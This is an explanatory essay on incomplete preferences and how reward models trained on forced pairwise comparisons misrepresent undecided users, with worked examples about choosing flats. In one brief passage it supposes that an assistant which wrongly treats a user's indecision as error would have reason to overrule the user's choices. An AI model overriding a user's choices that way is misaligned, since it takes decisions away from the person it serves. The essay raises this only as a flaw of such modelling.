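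Some of what looks like choice overload may therefore be due to incomplete preferences. As a list of flats gets longer, it becomes less likely that one flat is at least as good as all the others. For example, A+ is the best of {A+, A}, but if B is added, no flat is best because the user can't rank B against A+. Gerasimou points out that incompleteness also explains why overload disappears when a clearly superior option is added to a large menu. The overload model rules this out, because the extra option makes the menu more complex.

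People may also learn from the range of options they are offered. Overcoming Bias' *Why We Like Middle Options, Small Menus* describes a model by the economist Emir Kamenica in which uninformed buyers draw conclusions about products from what is on sale. A small range may suggest that the seller has picked out the good ones, so a larger range can put buyers off even if they have no trouble comparing the options. Stanford Magazine's *Study* (2017) reports more recent work by Simonson, which found that people's response to a large selection of jelly beans depended on how far along they were in deciding. The effect of a long list of flats may likewise differ between a user who is still deciding whether to move and one who is ready to pick.

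### When a user rents nothing

Suppose an assistant has shown a user ten flats: A, B, and eight others that are worse than A at every acceptable weight. Two weeks later, the user has not rented any of them. The table shows what each explanation for the delay predicts if something changes, with separate rows for tentative and assertive incompleteness.

| Why the user is waiting | Someone else rents B | E, better than all ten, appears | The assistant supplies missing facts | Time passes |
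|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flat is good enough | Still waits | Rents E if it is good enough | Rents if the facts make a flat good enough | Waits for a better flat, or lowers the threshold |
| No flat beats all the others, because facts are missing | Rents A | Rents E | Rents if the facts put one flat ahead | Still waits unless the facts emerge |
| No flat beats all the others, because the weights are unsettled | Rents A | Rents E | Usually still waits | Still waits unless the user settles on a weight |
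| There are too many flats | Still waits, unless nine is few enough | Still waits | Still waits, with more to read | May choose after working through the list |

The predictions about losing B and adding E follow from Gerasimou's models. The predictions about facts and time need further assumptions, especially for unsettled weights. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, point out that people who do not expect ever to compare two options gain nothing by postponing the choice. In their model, such people find the comparison unpleasant and prefer a shorter menu. Such a user might keep waiting just to avoid choosing, or might be relieved when somebody else rents B.

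A choice made at the last minute is weak evidence that the user now has a preference. Over five studies, *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* found that time pressure made people defer less when the choice involved a lot of conflict, but not when it involved little. If the user's lease is about to end and they finally take A, they may still be unable to rank it against B.

Losing B is the most informative of the four changes, because only a user who could not rank A and B should respond by renting A. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% probability that no flat is good enough, 30% that no flat beats all the others, and 20% that there are too many flats. These numbers are illustrative, though the poster's finding about poor options is one reason to make the first the highest. Someone else then rents B, and the user rents A within a week. Bayes' rule multiplies each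 starting probability by the chance of these events under that explanation, then divides each product by their sum, 0.225.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance that the user rents A | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flat is good enough | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 11% |
| No flat beats all the others | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 80% |
| There are too many flats | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 9% |

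If the user had not rented A that week, the probabilities would have become 61%, 15% and 23%. The arrival of E would help much less to tell the first two explanations apart, because a user would probably rent such a good flat under either.

The result depends heavily on the assumed chances. Losing B also shows the user that flats are going quickly, which could push anyone into renting A. If that raises the chance of renting A to 0.2 for a user who thought no flat was good enough and for a user who had too many to consider, the probability of indecisiveness rises only to 56%.

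How a user looks through the flats may provide further evidence. Dhar asked 30 students to think aloud. Those who declined to choose between two equally attractive options voiced more thoughts than those who chose, and divided their favourable thoughts almost equally between the two. In *Decide To Defer*, people who were willing to defer did so faster when the options were poor. Going back and forth between A and B for an hour therefore suggests a difficult comparison, while closing all ten listings within a minute suggests that none appealed. But people with complete preferences can also defer slowly. Bhatia and Mullett explain slow deferral with a model in which people gradually build up support for each option, and defer if no option has enough by the time they are ready to stop. Under this model, two nearly equal flats could produce the same delay.

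Instead of waiting for someone to rent B, the assistant can ask the user, "Would you take A if B weren't available? Would you take B if A weren't?" A user who says no to both probably thinks neither flat is good enough. If the user says yes to both, the assistant can ask them to choose between A and B without the other eight flats, in case the list was too long. If they still can't choose, it can use the small-improvement test, offering A+ in place of A, to check whether they are indifferent.

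## What goes wrong when a model learns from forced comparisons?

An assistant can ask its user follow-up questions, but much of its training relies on cruder questions that developers ask other people beforehand. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single score, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this method, which became widely known through ChatGPT.

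### The Bradley-Terry model in training

The most common reward model uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option i has a score rᵢ, and the chance that a person picks i over j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

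The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For each pair, training penalises the model by −log P(chosen over rejected). The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty.

This procedure assumes complete preferences in both its data and its scores. Every record has a chosen answer and a rejected one, so an annotator who cannot rank the two has to pick one anyway. Each option gets a single score, which cannot represent incomparability. The formula treats choices that don't fit the scores as noise, and Lambert describes the observed choices as a noisy reflection of each option's underlying strength.

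### Ties, "both are bad" and skipped pairs

Some systems let people do more than pick a winner. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, also had buttons for a tie and for "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. About 17% of the votes were "both are bad". In their model, a voter votes this way when neither answer meets their threshold for being acceptable. Such a voter is like a flat-hunter who likes none of the flats, rather than one who cannot choose between two good ones.

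The threshold for voting "both are bad" also changes over time. For the same pair of models, the share of these votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. Chen and colleagues conclude that a "both are bad" label from 2023 does not mean the same as one from 2024.

Someone who cannot rank two good answers would probably vote for a tie, and rating systems usually treat a tie as a sign that the two models are equally good. Chatbot Arena counted each tie as a win plus a loss, which pulls the two models' ratings together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried ignoring ties when updating the ratings. This improved predictions of later votes, including ties, by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts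 but were barely related to how close the two models' ratings were. A tie is therefore weak evidence about whether two models are equally good, although two answers to an easy question may well be equally good.

Reward models can also treat ties as a separate outcome. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that the plain Bradley-Terry model often leaves large score gaps between tied options, and it modifies the formula to pull their scores together. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed the usual version of the formula with ties in 1967. If the options' scores are rᵢ and rⱼ, the chance of picking i over j is 1 / (1 + k e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) for some k above 1, and the chance of a tie is whatever remains after counting the chances of picking i and of picking j.

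Treating a tie as a sign that two options have close scores is reasonable for indifference but not for incomparability. Suppose the user with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 reports a tie between A and B and between A+ and B, but always picks A+ over A. With k = 5, the value in *Reward Lightning*, A+ must score about 4.6 higher than A to win 95% of the time. Even if B's score is halfway between theirs, the model gives only a 32% chance of a tie between A+ and B, and a 66% chance that the user picks A+.

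AI systems now label many comparisons in place of people, and they seem to report ties less often than people do. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties, even though that label also covered pairs where both answers were poor. A prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tells AI judges to give the same letter when two outputs are equally good and when they cannot decide which is better, so the label doesn't show which they meant.

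Skipped pairs leave even less evidence. The standard penalty requires a chosen and a rejected answer, so a skipped pair contributes nothing to training. The reward model still scores both answers, but the gap between the scores depends on what it learned from other pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the data do not determine such scores outside the range of cases they cover.

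### Forced choices between the flats

Suppose an app repeatedly makes one user choose between two flats at a time, with no option to abstain. For each choice, the user goes by a weight drawn uniformly at random from 0.3 to 0.7.

- A beats B when the weight is above 0.5, which is half of the time.
- A+ scores 3 + 5.5w and B scores 8 − 5w, so A+ beats B when w is above 0.476. That is 56% of the range.
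- A+ beats A at every weight.

No Bradley-Terry scores fit all three results. Since A and B split the choices evenly, they must have the same score. A+ must then lead both by the same amount, so the formula gives it the same chance of beating either one. But A+ beats A 100% of the time and B only 56%.

Training would settle on a compromise. If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, these are the best-fitting chances:

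| Comparison | User's choices | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 34% |
| A+ over B | 56% | 72% |
| A+ over A | 100% | 84% |

The fitted scores put B well ahead of A, although the user picks each equally often when choosing between them. A scores lower because it loses every comparison with A+, while the data include no improved version of B. If we replaced A+ with a flat that improved on B by half a point of commute, A would score higher than B by the same margin. The learned ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other flats are in the data. An assistant that recommends the highest-scoring flat would always offer B rather than A in the first case and A rather than B in the second.

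The example is much older than reward models. Leonard Savage described a person torn between two trips. Adding a small bonus to one trip makes the person certain to choose it over the same trip without the bonus, but hardly affects the choice between the two original destinations. In 1960, Gérard Debreu made a related objection to R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which implies the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs. Debreu considered a listener choosing between two recordings of the same symphony and a piece by another composer. Under Luce's axiom, adding the second recording reduces the chances of choosing the first recording and the unrelated piece by the same proportion. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the most common model of noisy choice in alignment research is an instance of this axiom.

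### How conflict comes to look like error

Benavoli and colleagues prove a general result about people who settle forced choices in this way. Suppose a person has two utility functions, and let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which each favours x over y. When forced to choose, the person draws a weight w and picks x if

w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂ > 0.

The left-hand side equals d₂ + w(d₁ − d₂), and we can call it x's lead. If w has mean t and standard deviation τ, the lead has mean t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂ and standard deviation τ|d₁ − d₂|. Benavoli and colleagues assume that w stays close to t, so that its distribution is roughly normal. The chance of picking x is then approximately

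Φ( [t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂] / (τ |d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

A person who has a single utility function ν and makes random errors picks x over y with probability Φ([ν(x) − ν(y)] / (√2 σ)), where σ measures the size of the errors and is the same for every pair. This formula has the same form as the first person's. So to an observer, the first person, whose two utility functions are u₁ and u₂, looks like someone who has the single utility function t u₁ + (1 − t) u₂ and makes errors. But the size of these apparent errors varies from pair to pair, in proportion to |d₁ − d₂|, the extent to which the two utility functions disagree about the pair.

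For the flats, the two utilities are the scores for space and commute. A weight spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.115.

| Comparison | d₁ (space) | d₂ (commute) | Mean lead | Standard deviation | Chance from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 | −5 | 0 | 1.15 | 50% |
| A+ over B | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 58% |
| A+ over A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | Over 99.9% |

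The formula gives 58% for A+ over B instead of the exact 56% because an evenly spread weight is not normally distributed. A+ has the same mean lead over A as over B, but the apparent noise is 21 times as large in the comparison with B.

The user does not really want one flat over the other, and has made no mistakes in choosing between them. But a reward model that assumes equal noise for every pair can explain an even split between A and B in only two ways. Either the flats are almost equal in value to the user, or the user often makes mistakes. Both explanations would mislead an assistant. If the flats were almost equal, a small improvement to either should settle the choice, but it does not. An assistant that thought the user often made mistakes would expect more data to gradually reveal the flat they really wanted, and would have a reason to overrule some of their choices.

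Developers could let the noise vary between pairs. The model would then predict this user's choices almost perfectly, but it would still score A+ above B by 0.25. Anyone who treated the score as the user's utility would conclude that the user prefers A+ to B.

### Conflict within a person and disagreement between people

Reward models usually learn from many annotators at once, and disagreement among annotators can produce the same data as indecision. Suppose each annotator has a settled weight, and these weights are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. Half pick A over B, 56% pick A+ over B, and all pick A+ over A. If each annotator sees each pair once, the pooled data look exactly like data from people who are all undecided.

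A developer could tell the two cases apart by asking the same people again. Annotators with settled weights would repeat their answers, apart from slips, while an undecided annotator who draws a new weight each time would reverse the choice between A and B half of the time. Developers can deal with disagreement by learning a separate score for each annotator or by deciding whose preferences should count, but neither helps with a person who has no settled weight. As Wang points out, a group of ethics experts could all be certain that no single set of weights is correct.

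### What a single pick leaves open

Even when one person chooses without error, the choice has several possible explanations. In Wang's example, someone chooses a trip to Lisbon over one to Barcelona. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, been unable to rank the two and picked arbitrarily, or been unable to rank them at first and then formed a preference by thinking it over. All three cases produce the same record, so Wang concludes that an AI system trained on such data cannot reliably learn the person's values.

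That is right about a single pick but too strong about behaviour in general, since repeated choices from overlapping menus can be evidence against a settled preference. A preference someone has just formed is harder to distinguish from one they have always had, because both produce the same choices from then on. Only choices made before the preference formed would show a difference, and a dataset with one pick per pair won't contain them.

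The reward model's uncertainty does not identify these cases either. A predicted chance near 50% could mean that the options are equally good, that the model lacks data, or that people cannot rank them. Wang makes this point about measures of how evenly an AI system spreads its probabilities. In the example of the flats, the prediction is not even near 50%, since the fitted model gives A a 34% chance of being chosen over B.

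Tan and colleagues argue that a single utility function is the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, however well it is learned. People sometimes value things on separate scales, as when someone must choose between a democratic country where they would risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom. A single utility function can at best approximate what such people want. A system that maximises it may reliably steer people towards some careers or forms of society over others before they have formed any preference between them.

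Tan and colleagues propose aligning assistants with norms that suit their role, such as the ideal of a good assistant. Wang objects that the same problem arises for these norms, which can also conflict with no fixed way to trade one off against another. The objection seems right, but it does not justify using a single score. Both arguments imply that a system needs a way to represent options that have no ranking.

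### Where forced comparisons are good enough

Benavoli and colleagues call the current procedure "flawed from the start" because it does not let people say that two options are incomparable. Defenders can answer that people can use a single scale of value without believing in one. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation, useful because it gives a simple training objective, and Lambert says it often works well.

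On the flats, the approximation misses all three rates by 16 percentage points, but it ranks A+ above A, which is this user's only preference among the three. It gets this ranking right because, when every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores rank options by their total number of wins. If the user prefers x to y, then x beats each other option at least as often as y does, and it also beats y, so x gets the higher score. The learned score is therefore an Aumann utility, and the flat with the highest score is always undominated.

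This defence covers rough predictions of what people will pick and any use that needs only one acceptable option, such as filtering out bad answers or choosing one good answer from several drafts. The guarantee can fail when some pairs appear much more often than others, as they do in most real data. It also doesn't cover inferring preferences from the scores, because an Aumann utility does not show which gaps between scores reflect a preference. An assistant needs that information if it uses the scores to decide whether to show both flats or whether to check with the user before acting.

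Another reply is that incomparable pairs may be rare in simple tasks. Tan and colleagues accept scalar rewards in narrow contexts where people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework. They also note that annotators usually judge something specific, such as how well an answer follows its instructions, rather than what would be best for them overall. Forced comparisons are therefore unlikely to cause much trouble for a reward model that checks homework.

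Travel is less clear, since Wang's example of a hard choice, between Lisbon and Barcelona, is about travel. But Wang thinks it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily in that case, because so little is at stake. The reply therefore covers tasks with one agreed standard and tasks where a wrong ranking does little harm. It doesn't cover a general assistant that uses the same scores to advise on homes, jobs or medical treatment. The reply may also become weaker as models improve, because once few answers are plainly bad, more of the remaining comparisons could be between answers that are good in different ways.

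Critics of forced choice usually want to give annotators a "cannot compare" option. Wang is also critical of preference data but doubts that this would work. Annotators would have to distinguish incomparability from both indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work. Training a few experts to do this would make the data less representative.

The evidence for this doubt is mixed. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could tell indifference from not knowing in an easy case, but they also said "I don't know" when they lacked facts. The experiment did not test whether annotators can make the distinction for long AI answers.

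This last reply is therefore a reason to be cautious about adding the label to large annotation projects that give annotators little training, but it does not make the forced picks more informative. The reply is also weak when an assistant is learning about one user, because the assistant can use the small-improvement test, which the user can answer without knowing what incomparability is.

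## How can an assistant learn a set of utilities instead of one?

The small-improvement test can show that a user does not rank A against B, but an assistant that compares hundreds of flats also needs the utilities behind that answer. In the simplest case, the assistant knows which criteria matter and how each flat scores on them, and only needs to learn the user's range of weights. It can find both ends of the range by asking about trades, as long as the user may answer "I can't say".

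### Asking about trades

Suppose the assistant offers a move to a flat with g more points of space and l fewer points of commute. At weight w, the move changes the overall score by

wg − (1 − w)l,

which is positive when g/l is greater than (1 − w)/w. That threshold is 7/3 at w = 0.3 and 3/7 at w = 0.7. The user therefore accepts the move at every weight in the range only if g/l is at least 7/3, or about 2.3 points of space per point of commute. They refuse it at every weight only if g/l is at most 3/7, or about 0.43. For any ratio in between, they have no sure answer. Moving from B to A gains 5 points of space and loses 5 of commute, so its ratio is 1.

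Every trade has a break-even weight, l/(g + l), at which the gain and the loss cancel out. A sure yes shows that the user's whole range is at or above this weight, and a sure no shows that it is at or below it. "I can't say" shows that the break-even weight is inside the range. Here is how the user with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 would answer seven questions:

| Space gained per point of commute lost | Break-even weight | Answer | What the assistant learns |
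|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Can't say | The range includes 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | Yes | The lower end is at least 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | Can't say | The lower end is below 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.29 | Yes | The lower end is at least 0.29 |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | No | The upper end is at most 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | Can't say | The upper end is above 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | No | The upper end is at most 0.71 |

The user's answers show that the range starts between 0.29 and 0.33 and ends between 0.67 and 0.71. If each question halved the remaining interval, 13 questions would be enough to locate both ends to within 0.01. A user with a fixed weight of 0.5 would hesitate only over the one-for-one trade, so the questions also distinguish indifference from incomparability.

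The method relies on the score being linear. If an extra point of space is worth less in a large flat than in a small one, the ratios found near one flat will not hold near another, and the assistant has to ask the questions again. The method also relies on users meaning the same thing by "I can't say". Someone who gives that answer to get through the questions quickly will seem to have a wider range than they do.

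Decision-support software for problems with several criteria has long used similar reasoning. In robust ordinal regression, a user ranks a few options they know well, and the software keeps every value function that agrees with those rankings. One option is "necessarily" preferred to another if all the remaining functions score it at least as high, and "possibly" preferred if at least one does. Incremental elicitation adds a rule for choosing the next question, usually the one whose answer should narrow the set most usefully, and stops when the set is small enough to support a decision.

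Necessary preference applies the multi-utility rule to whatever functions remain. However, these methods usually treat the remaining functions as candidates for the user's one true value function, so they treat "I can't say" as an unanswered question. In the table, those answers provide half of the information. The yes and no answers show that the user's weights lie between 0.29 and 0.71, which is also true of a user with a settled weight of 0.6. Only the "can't say" answers show that the range extends at least from 0.33 to 0.67.

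### A model with four labels

The assistant often does not know the user's utilities even roughly, and has to learn them from labelled comparisons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model to do this. An expert compares two sequences of actions, such as two drives by an autonomous car, and labels the first as better than, worse than, as good as or incomparable to the second. Developers commonly discard pairs that the expert cannot rank, but this model treats them as evidence that the expert's objectives conflict.

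The model gives each option d utilities. Let δ₁ to δ_d be the amounts by which each utility favours the first option over the second, and let SD be their standard deviation (dividing by d, not d − 1). Each label has a score:

- better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2;
- worse: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2;
- indifferent: α;
- incomparable: γ√d × SD + β.

The probability of a label is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four labels. The constants α and β set how readily the expert uses "indifferent" and "incomparable", and γ sets how strongly conflict between the utilities raises the probability of "incomparable". With one utility and no "incomparable" label, this becomes Roger Davidson's 1970 model of ties, and removing "indifferent" as well gives the Bradley-Terry model.

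For the flats, the two utilities can be the scores at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, with γ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0. A scores 2 lower than B under the first utility and 2 higher under the second. The differences sum to zero and have a standard deviation of 2, so the score for "incomparable" is √2 × 2, or about 2.83.

| Label | A against B | A+ against B | A+ against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 5% | 5% | 22% |
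| Worse | 5% | 3% | 13% |
| Indifferent | 13% | 11% | 46% |
| Incomparable | 78% | 80% | 19% |

The model passes the small-improvement test, since "incomparable" remains the most likely label when A+ replaces A. But it does badly when comparing A+ with A, where the user is certain. A+ leads by only 0.15 and 0.35, which the model treats as near-ties, so "indifferent" is the most likely label. At this scale, the model would miss most small but sure preferences.

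Training can correct this by scaling up the utilities. If all the scores were ten times as large, "better" would have a 64% chance for A+ against A, and "incomparable" would be almost certain for A against B. Scaling does not help with the earlier flat option D, which ties with A at w = 0.3 and leads by 0.4 at w = 0.7. The user prefers D to A, but with γ = 1, "incomparable" outscores "better" for this pair at every scale. With scores ten times as large, "incomparable" has a 62% chance.

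The cause is the value of γ. With two utilities and β = 0, the score for "better" minus the score for "incomparable" is

(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 − γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2.

At γ = 1/√2, or about 0.707, this equals the smaller of δ₁ and δ₂. "Better" then outscores "incomparable" exactly when both utilities favour the first option, which is very nearly the multi-utility rule. Drago and colleagues prove that γ must be below 0.707 for "better" to always be likelier than "incomparable" when both utilities favour the first option. With four or more utilities, no value of γ both achieves this and makes "incomparable" the likeliest label for every extreme conflict. The standard deviation is a poor measure of conflict because it ignores whether the differences have the same sign. An option that is better by 10 under one utility and by 1 under another has a large spread, although both utilities favour it.

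### What the labels can recover

The Bradley-Terry model is easy to train partly because its penalty is a convex function of the difference in scores. A convex function has no separate valleys, so a program that keeps moving downhill will reach the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more utilities, no model can have a convex penalty for all four labels and also behave sensibly at the extremes. In the example, the penalty for the label "incomparable" is 0.25 when the differences are −2 and 2, or 2 and −2, but it rises to 1.74 halfway between, where both are zero. The penalty has two valleys because the label does not specify which utility favours A. Swapping the two utilities for every pair of flats does no harm, but training could get stuck with them swapped for one pair and not for another.

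If training finds the best fit, the gap between the true and learned label probabilities shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. If training stops at another local minimum, the bound on this gap has an extra term proportional to how often the expert says "incomparable", and more data do not remove it. For two utilities, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best fit by solving a limited number of convex problems. They leave the case of three or more utilities open. These guarantees assume that each utility is a weighted sum of known features, as it is for the flats.

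Even exact label probabilities would not fully determine the utilities. They determine the sum of the utilities, but the differences between them only up to scale, because halving those differences and doubling γ leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose a developer sets γ = 2 for a user whose true γ is 1. Training would then recover utilities with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.3 and 0.7. Both pairs predict the same labels but imply different preferences. Gaining 2 points of space and losing 1 point of commute is an improvement at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, but the user, whose weights range from 0.3 to 0.7, cannot rank that change as better or worse.

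The four labels therefore recover the middle of this user's range but not its width. Asking about trades recovers the width because this method treats the point where the user's answer changes from "yes" to "I can't say" as the point where their utilities start to disagree. Fixing γ at 0.707 would add nearly the same convention to the four-label model when there are two utilities.

With two utilities, the only other ambiguity is which one to call the first. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities produce the same scores, because the scores depend only on the total and the spread of the differences. If the user also cared about noise, the assistant could learn that their criteria conflict over two flats without learning which criteria cause the conflict.

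The developer must also supply the number of utilities. Drago and colleagues consider this reasonable because the developer can decide which objectives matter and tell the expert. The developer could instead estimate the number by checking which value gives the best predictions of unseen labels, though finding the smallest number that fits is hard for the same reason that computing order dimension is hard. An assistant can avoid some of these problems by asking for more than an overall label, such as which of two flats is better for commuting. This takes more of the user's time, but it identifies the criteria directly.

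### Learning from ticked listings

If users tick every flat they would accept, the assistant can learn from whole menus instead of pairs. A user may tick both A and B, but drop A once A+ is added to the menu. A model that gives each flat a single score and predicts that the user ticks everything above a fixed threshold can't capture this, because its prediction for A doesn't depend on what else is on the menu.

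Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, train a neural network that gives each option several utilities, and predict that people choose every option that no other option dominates. Training mainly penalizes the network when another option dominates, or nearly dominates, one that the person chose, and when nothing dominates an option that the person rejected. A third part of the penalty keeps similar options close together, and removing it significantly reduced accuracy. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier tested the method on 14 artificial problems with known objectives. Their accuracy measure averages the shares of chosen and rejected options that the network classifies correctly, so random guessing scores 50%. The network scored over 90% on five problems and beat guessing on all 14.

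*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) starts from the same rule but also tracks the learner's uncertainty. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which similar options usually have similar values. The method begins with one such distribution for each utility and updates them all after each choice, using two conditions: no chosen option dominates another, and each rejected option is dominated by at least one chosen option. The method is easy to use because the person never has to say which chosen option was better than a rejected one, but larger menus are harder to learn from because there are more candidates for the better option.

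In one test with two known utilities, going from 50 menus to 150 made the estimates more accurate and reduced the uncertainty around each curve, but both utilities remained. The method can also choose the number of utilities by adding one at a time and checking how well the model predicts each menu from the others. With 50 menus of three options, the predictive score (higher is better) was −882 for one utility, −34 for two and −42 for three, so the method correctly chose two. On five real datasets with three measured outcomes each, such as the roughness, strength and elongation of 3D-printed parts, it always chose three utilities.

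Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga also compared this method with models that had to learn from a single winner per pair. When two options were incomparable, the winner came from a coin toss or from a majority of the three outcomes. The method that allowed both options to be chosen was 88–93% accurate, compared with 73–84% for the coin toss and 80–93% for the majority. It was more accurate in every comparison except one. But a program generated all the choices using the same rule that the method assumes, so the results show how much accuracy is lost by forcing choices when that rule is correct, not how often people follow it.

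The method also cannot distinguish incomparability from indifference. It assumes that no two options are equally good, so a model with one utility gives zero probability to someone ticking two flats. The user with a fixed weight of 0.5 finds A and B equally good, and ticking both even once would rule that model out. The very low scores for one utility are evidence that people sometimes chose several options, not that their objectives conflicted. An assistant that used this method would need to add improved versions of some flats to the menus, or allow for ties.

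Another assumption is that people tick every undominated option. Benavoli and colleagues, in the paper on assistance games, also describe people who tick only best-for-some options, which score highest under at least one of the person's utilities. The two rules agree for pairs. From {A, B, C}, the user with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 would tick all three flats under the first rule but only A and B under the second. A learner that wrongly assumed the first rule would conclude that either A is better than C at every weight or B is, which contradicts the user's choices from {A, C} and {B, C}.

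The assistant also learns less from ticks than from trades about how much each utility varies, because stretching or squeezing either utility without changing its order leaves every choice the same. It can learn that B is better than A under one utility and worse under the other, but not how much A would have to improve to be better under both. It can estimate that only by seeing many flats between A and B.

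### Partial orderings and reward models that must agree

Some methods accept incomplete rankings as data but still learn a single score. One is LEOPARD, which Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) introduce in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. It takes comparisons and both good and bad demonstrations of a task, and turns them all into partial orderings. It then treats each option in an ordering as the person's choice from a set of that option and everything ranked below it.

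If the only information is that A+ is better than A, the model's only informative term is the probability of choosing A+ over A. B contributes a factor of 1 whatever its score, because nothing ranks below it. B's score therefore depends on other data and on a term that favours smooth scores. Brown and colleagues prove that if the penalty is low enough, the scores agree with every ranking in the data. LEOPARD thus learns a completion of the person's preferences. It can learn when comparisons are missing, but it does not treat their absence as evidence that the person has no ranking, and afterwards it will rank A against B like any other pair.

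Wang proposes implementing the multi-utility representation in software by keeping several reward models with different weights. If every model scores one option higher, the system prefers it. If each model scores the two options equally, the system is indifferent. If the models disagree, the choice is hard. Wang takes the idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury whose members each have a permissible ranking. Two models, one at w = 0.3 and the other at w = 0.7, reproduce the flat-hunter's preferences exactly, including the result of the small-improvement test.

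Wang presents this as a conceptual proposal and does not test it. The main gap is how to find the weights. Engineers usually build an ensemble by training several copies of a model on the same data from different starting points. The copies' predictions differ where data are scarce, and the differences fade as data accumulate. With enough data on the forced choices between A, A+ and B, every copy of the Bradley-Terry model would learn the same scores, with B well ahead of A. The whole ensemble would then rank B above A, even though the user has no preference between them. Requiring the models to agree therefore helps only if they differ because the user's own weights do, and the assistant has to learn about those differing weights from answers such as "I can't say".

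### Is the assistant uncertain or is the user undecided?

An assistant may have a set of utilities because it has yet to identify the user's single utility, or because the user is undecided and has several. More data should narrow the set to one utility in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assume there is one true reward function and call the set of rewards consistent with all the feedback the "feasible set". New feedback can rule rewards out of this set but can't add any. They measure how much the remaining uncertainty matters by the worst loss it could cause in the task at hand. An assistant can therefore stop asking questions before it has found the true reward function.

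Suppose an assistant uses this approach with the undecided user and forces every choice. On Monday the user picks A over B, which is possible only if w is at least 0.5. On Tuesday they pick B over A+, which is possible only if w is at most 0.476. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the feasible set is empty. This is a useful warning that the user may not have a single weight, but one of the choices could equally have been a slip. Most learning methods allow for slips, which removes the warning. With enough forced choices, such a method would converge on a single weight near 0.5, so a shrinking set is not evidence that the user had a single weight all along.

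Several kinds of observation can separate the two cases:

- **Sure answers about trades.** For a settled user, further questions narrow the gap between "yes" and "no" until almost nothing is left. Ten well-chosen questions would reduce an interval from 0.3 to 0.7 to a width of about 0.0004. For an undecided user, they locate the ends of the gap more precisely but do not close it.
- **Repeated questions.** Only an undecided user should often reverse a forced choice.
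- **The pairs on which the user wavers.** Wavering between very different flats suggests indecision, not slips.
- **New facts.** Hesitation that new facts resolve was only tentative.

As an example of the second, suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to be settled or undecided. A settled user has a 5% chance of a slip on each choice, and an undecided one is equally likely to pick A or B each time. The assistant offers the same choice twice. A settled user reverses 9.5% of the time and an undecided one 50% of the time, so a reversal raises the probability that the user is undecided from 50% to 84%. If the user instead gives the same answer four times in a row, the probability that they are settled rises to 87%. These figures assume independent answers, but someone who remembers their last answer may repeat it to be consistent. Changing tastes can also cause reversals.

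### When the assistant is unsure about the set itself

The two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. The user is undecided, and the assistant does not know exactly how undecided. After the seven questions about trades, for instance, it knows each end of the user's range only to within about 0.05. For any pair of flats where one is roomier and the other has a shorter commute, it can work out the break-even weight and read off what it knows:

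| Break-even weight | What the assistant knows |
|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | The user prefers the roomier flat |
| 0.29 to 0.33 | The user prefers the roomier flat or has no preference |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | The user has no preference |
| 0.67 to 0.71 | The user prefers the shorter commute or has no preference |
| Above 0.71 | The user prefers the shorter commute |

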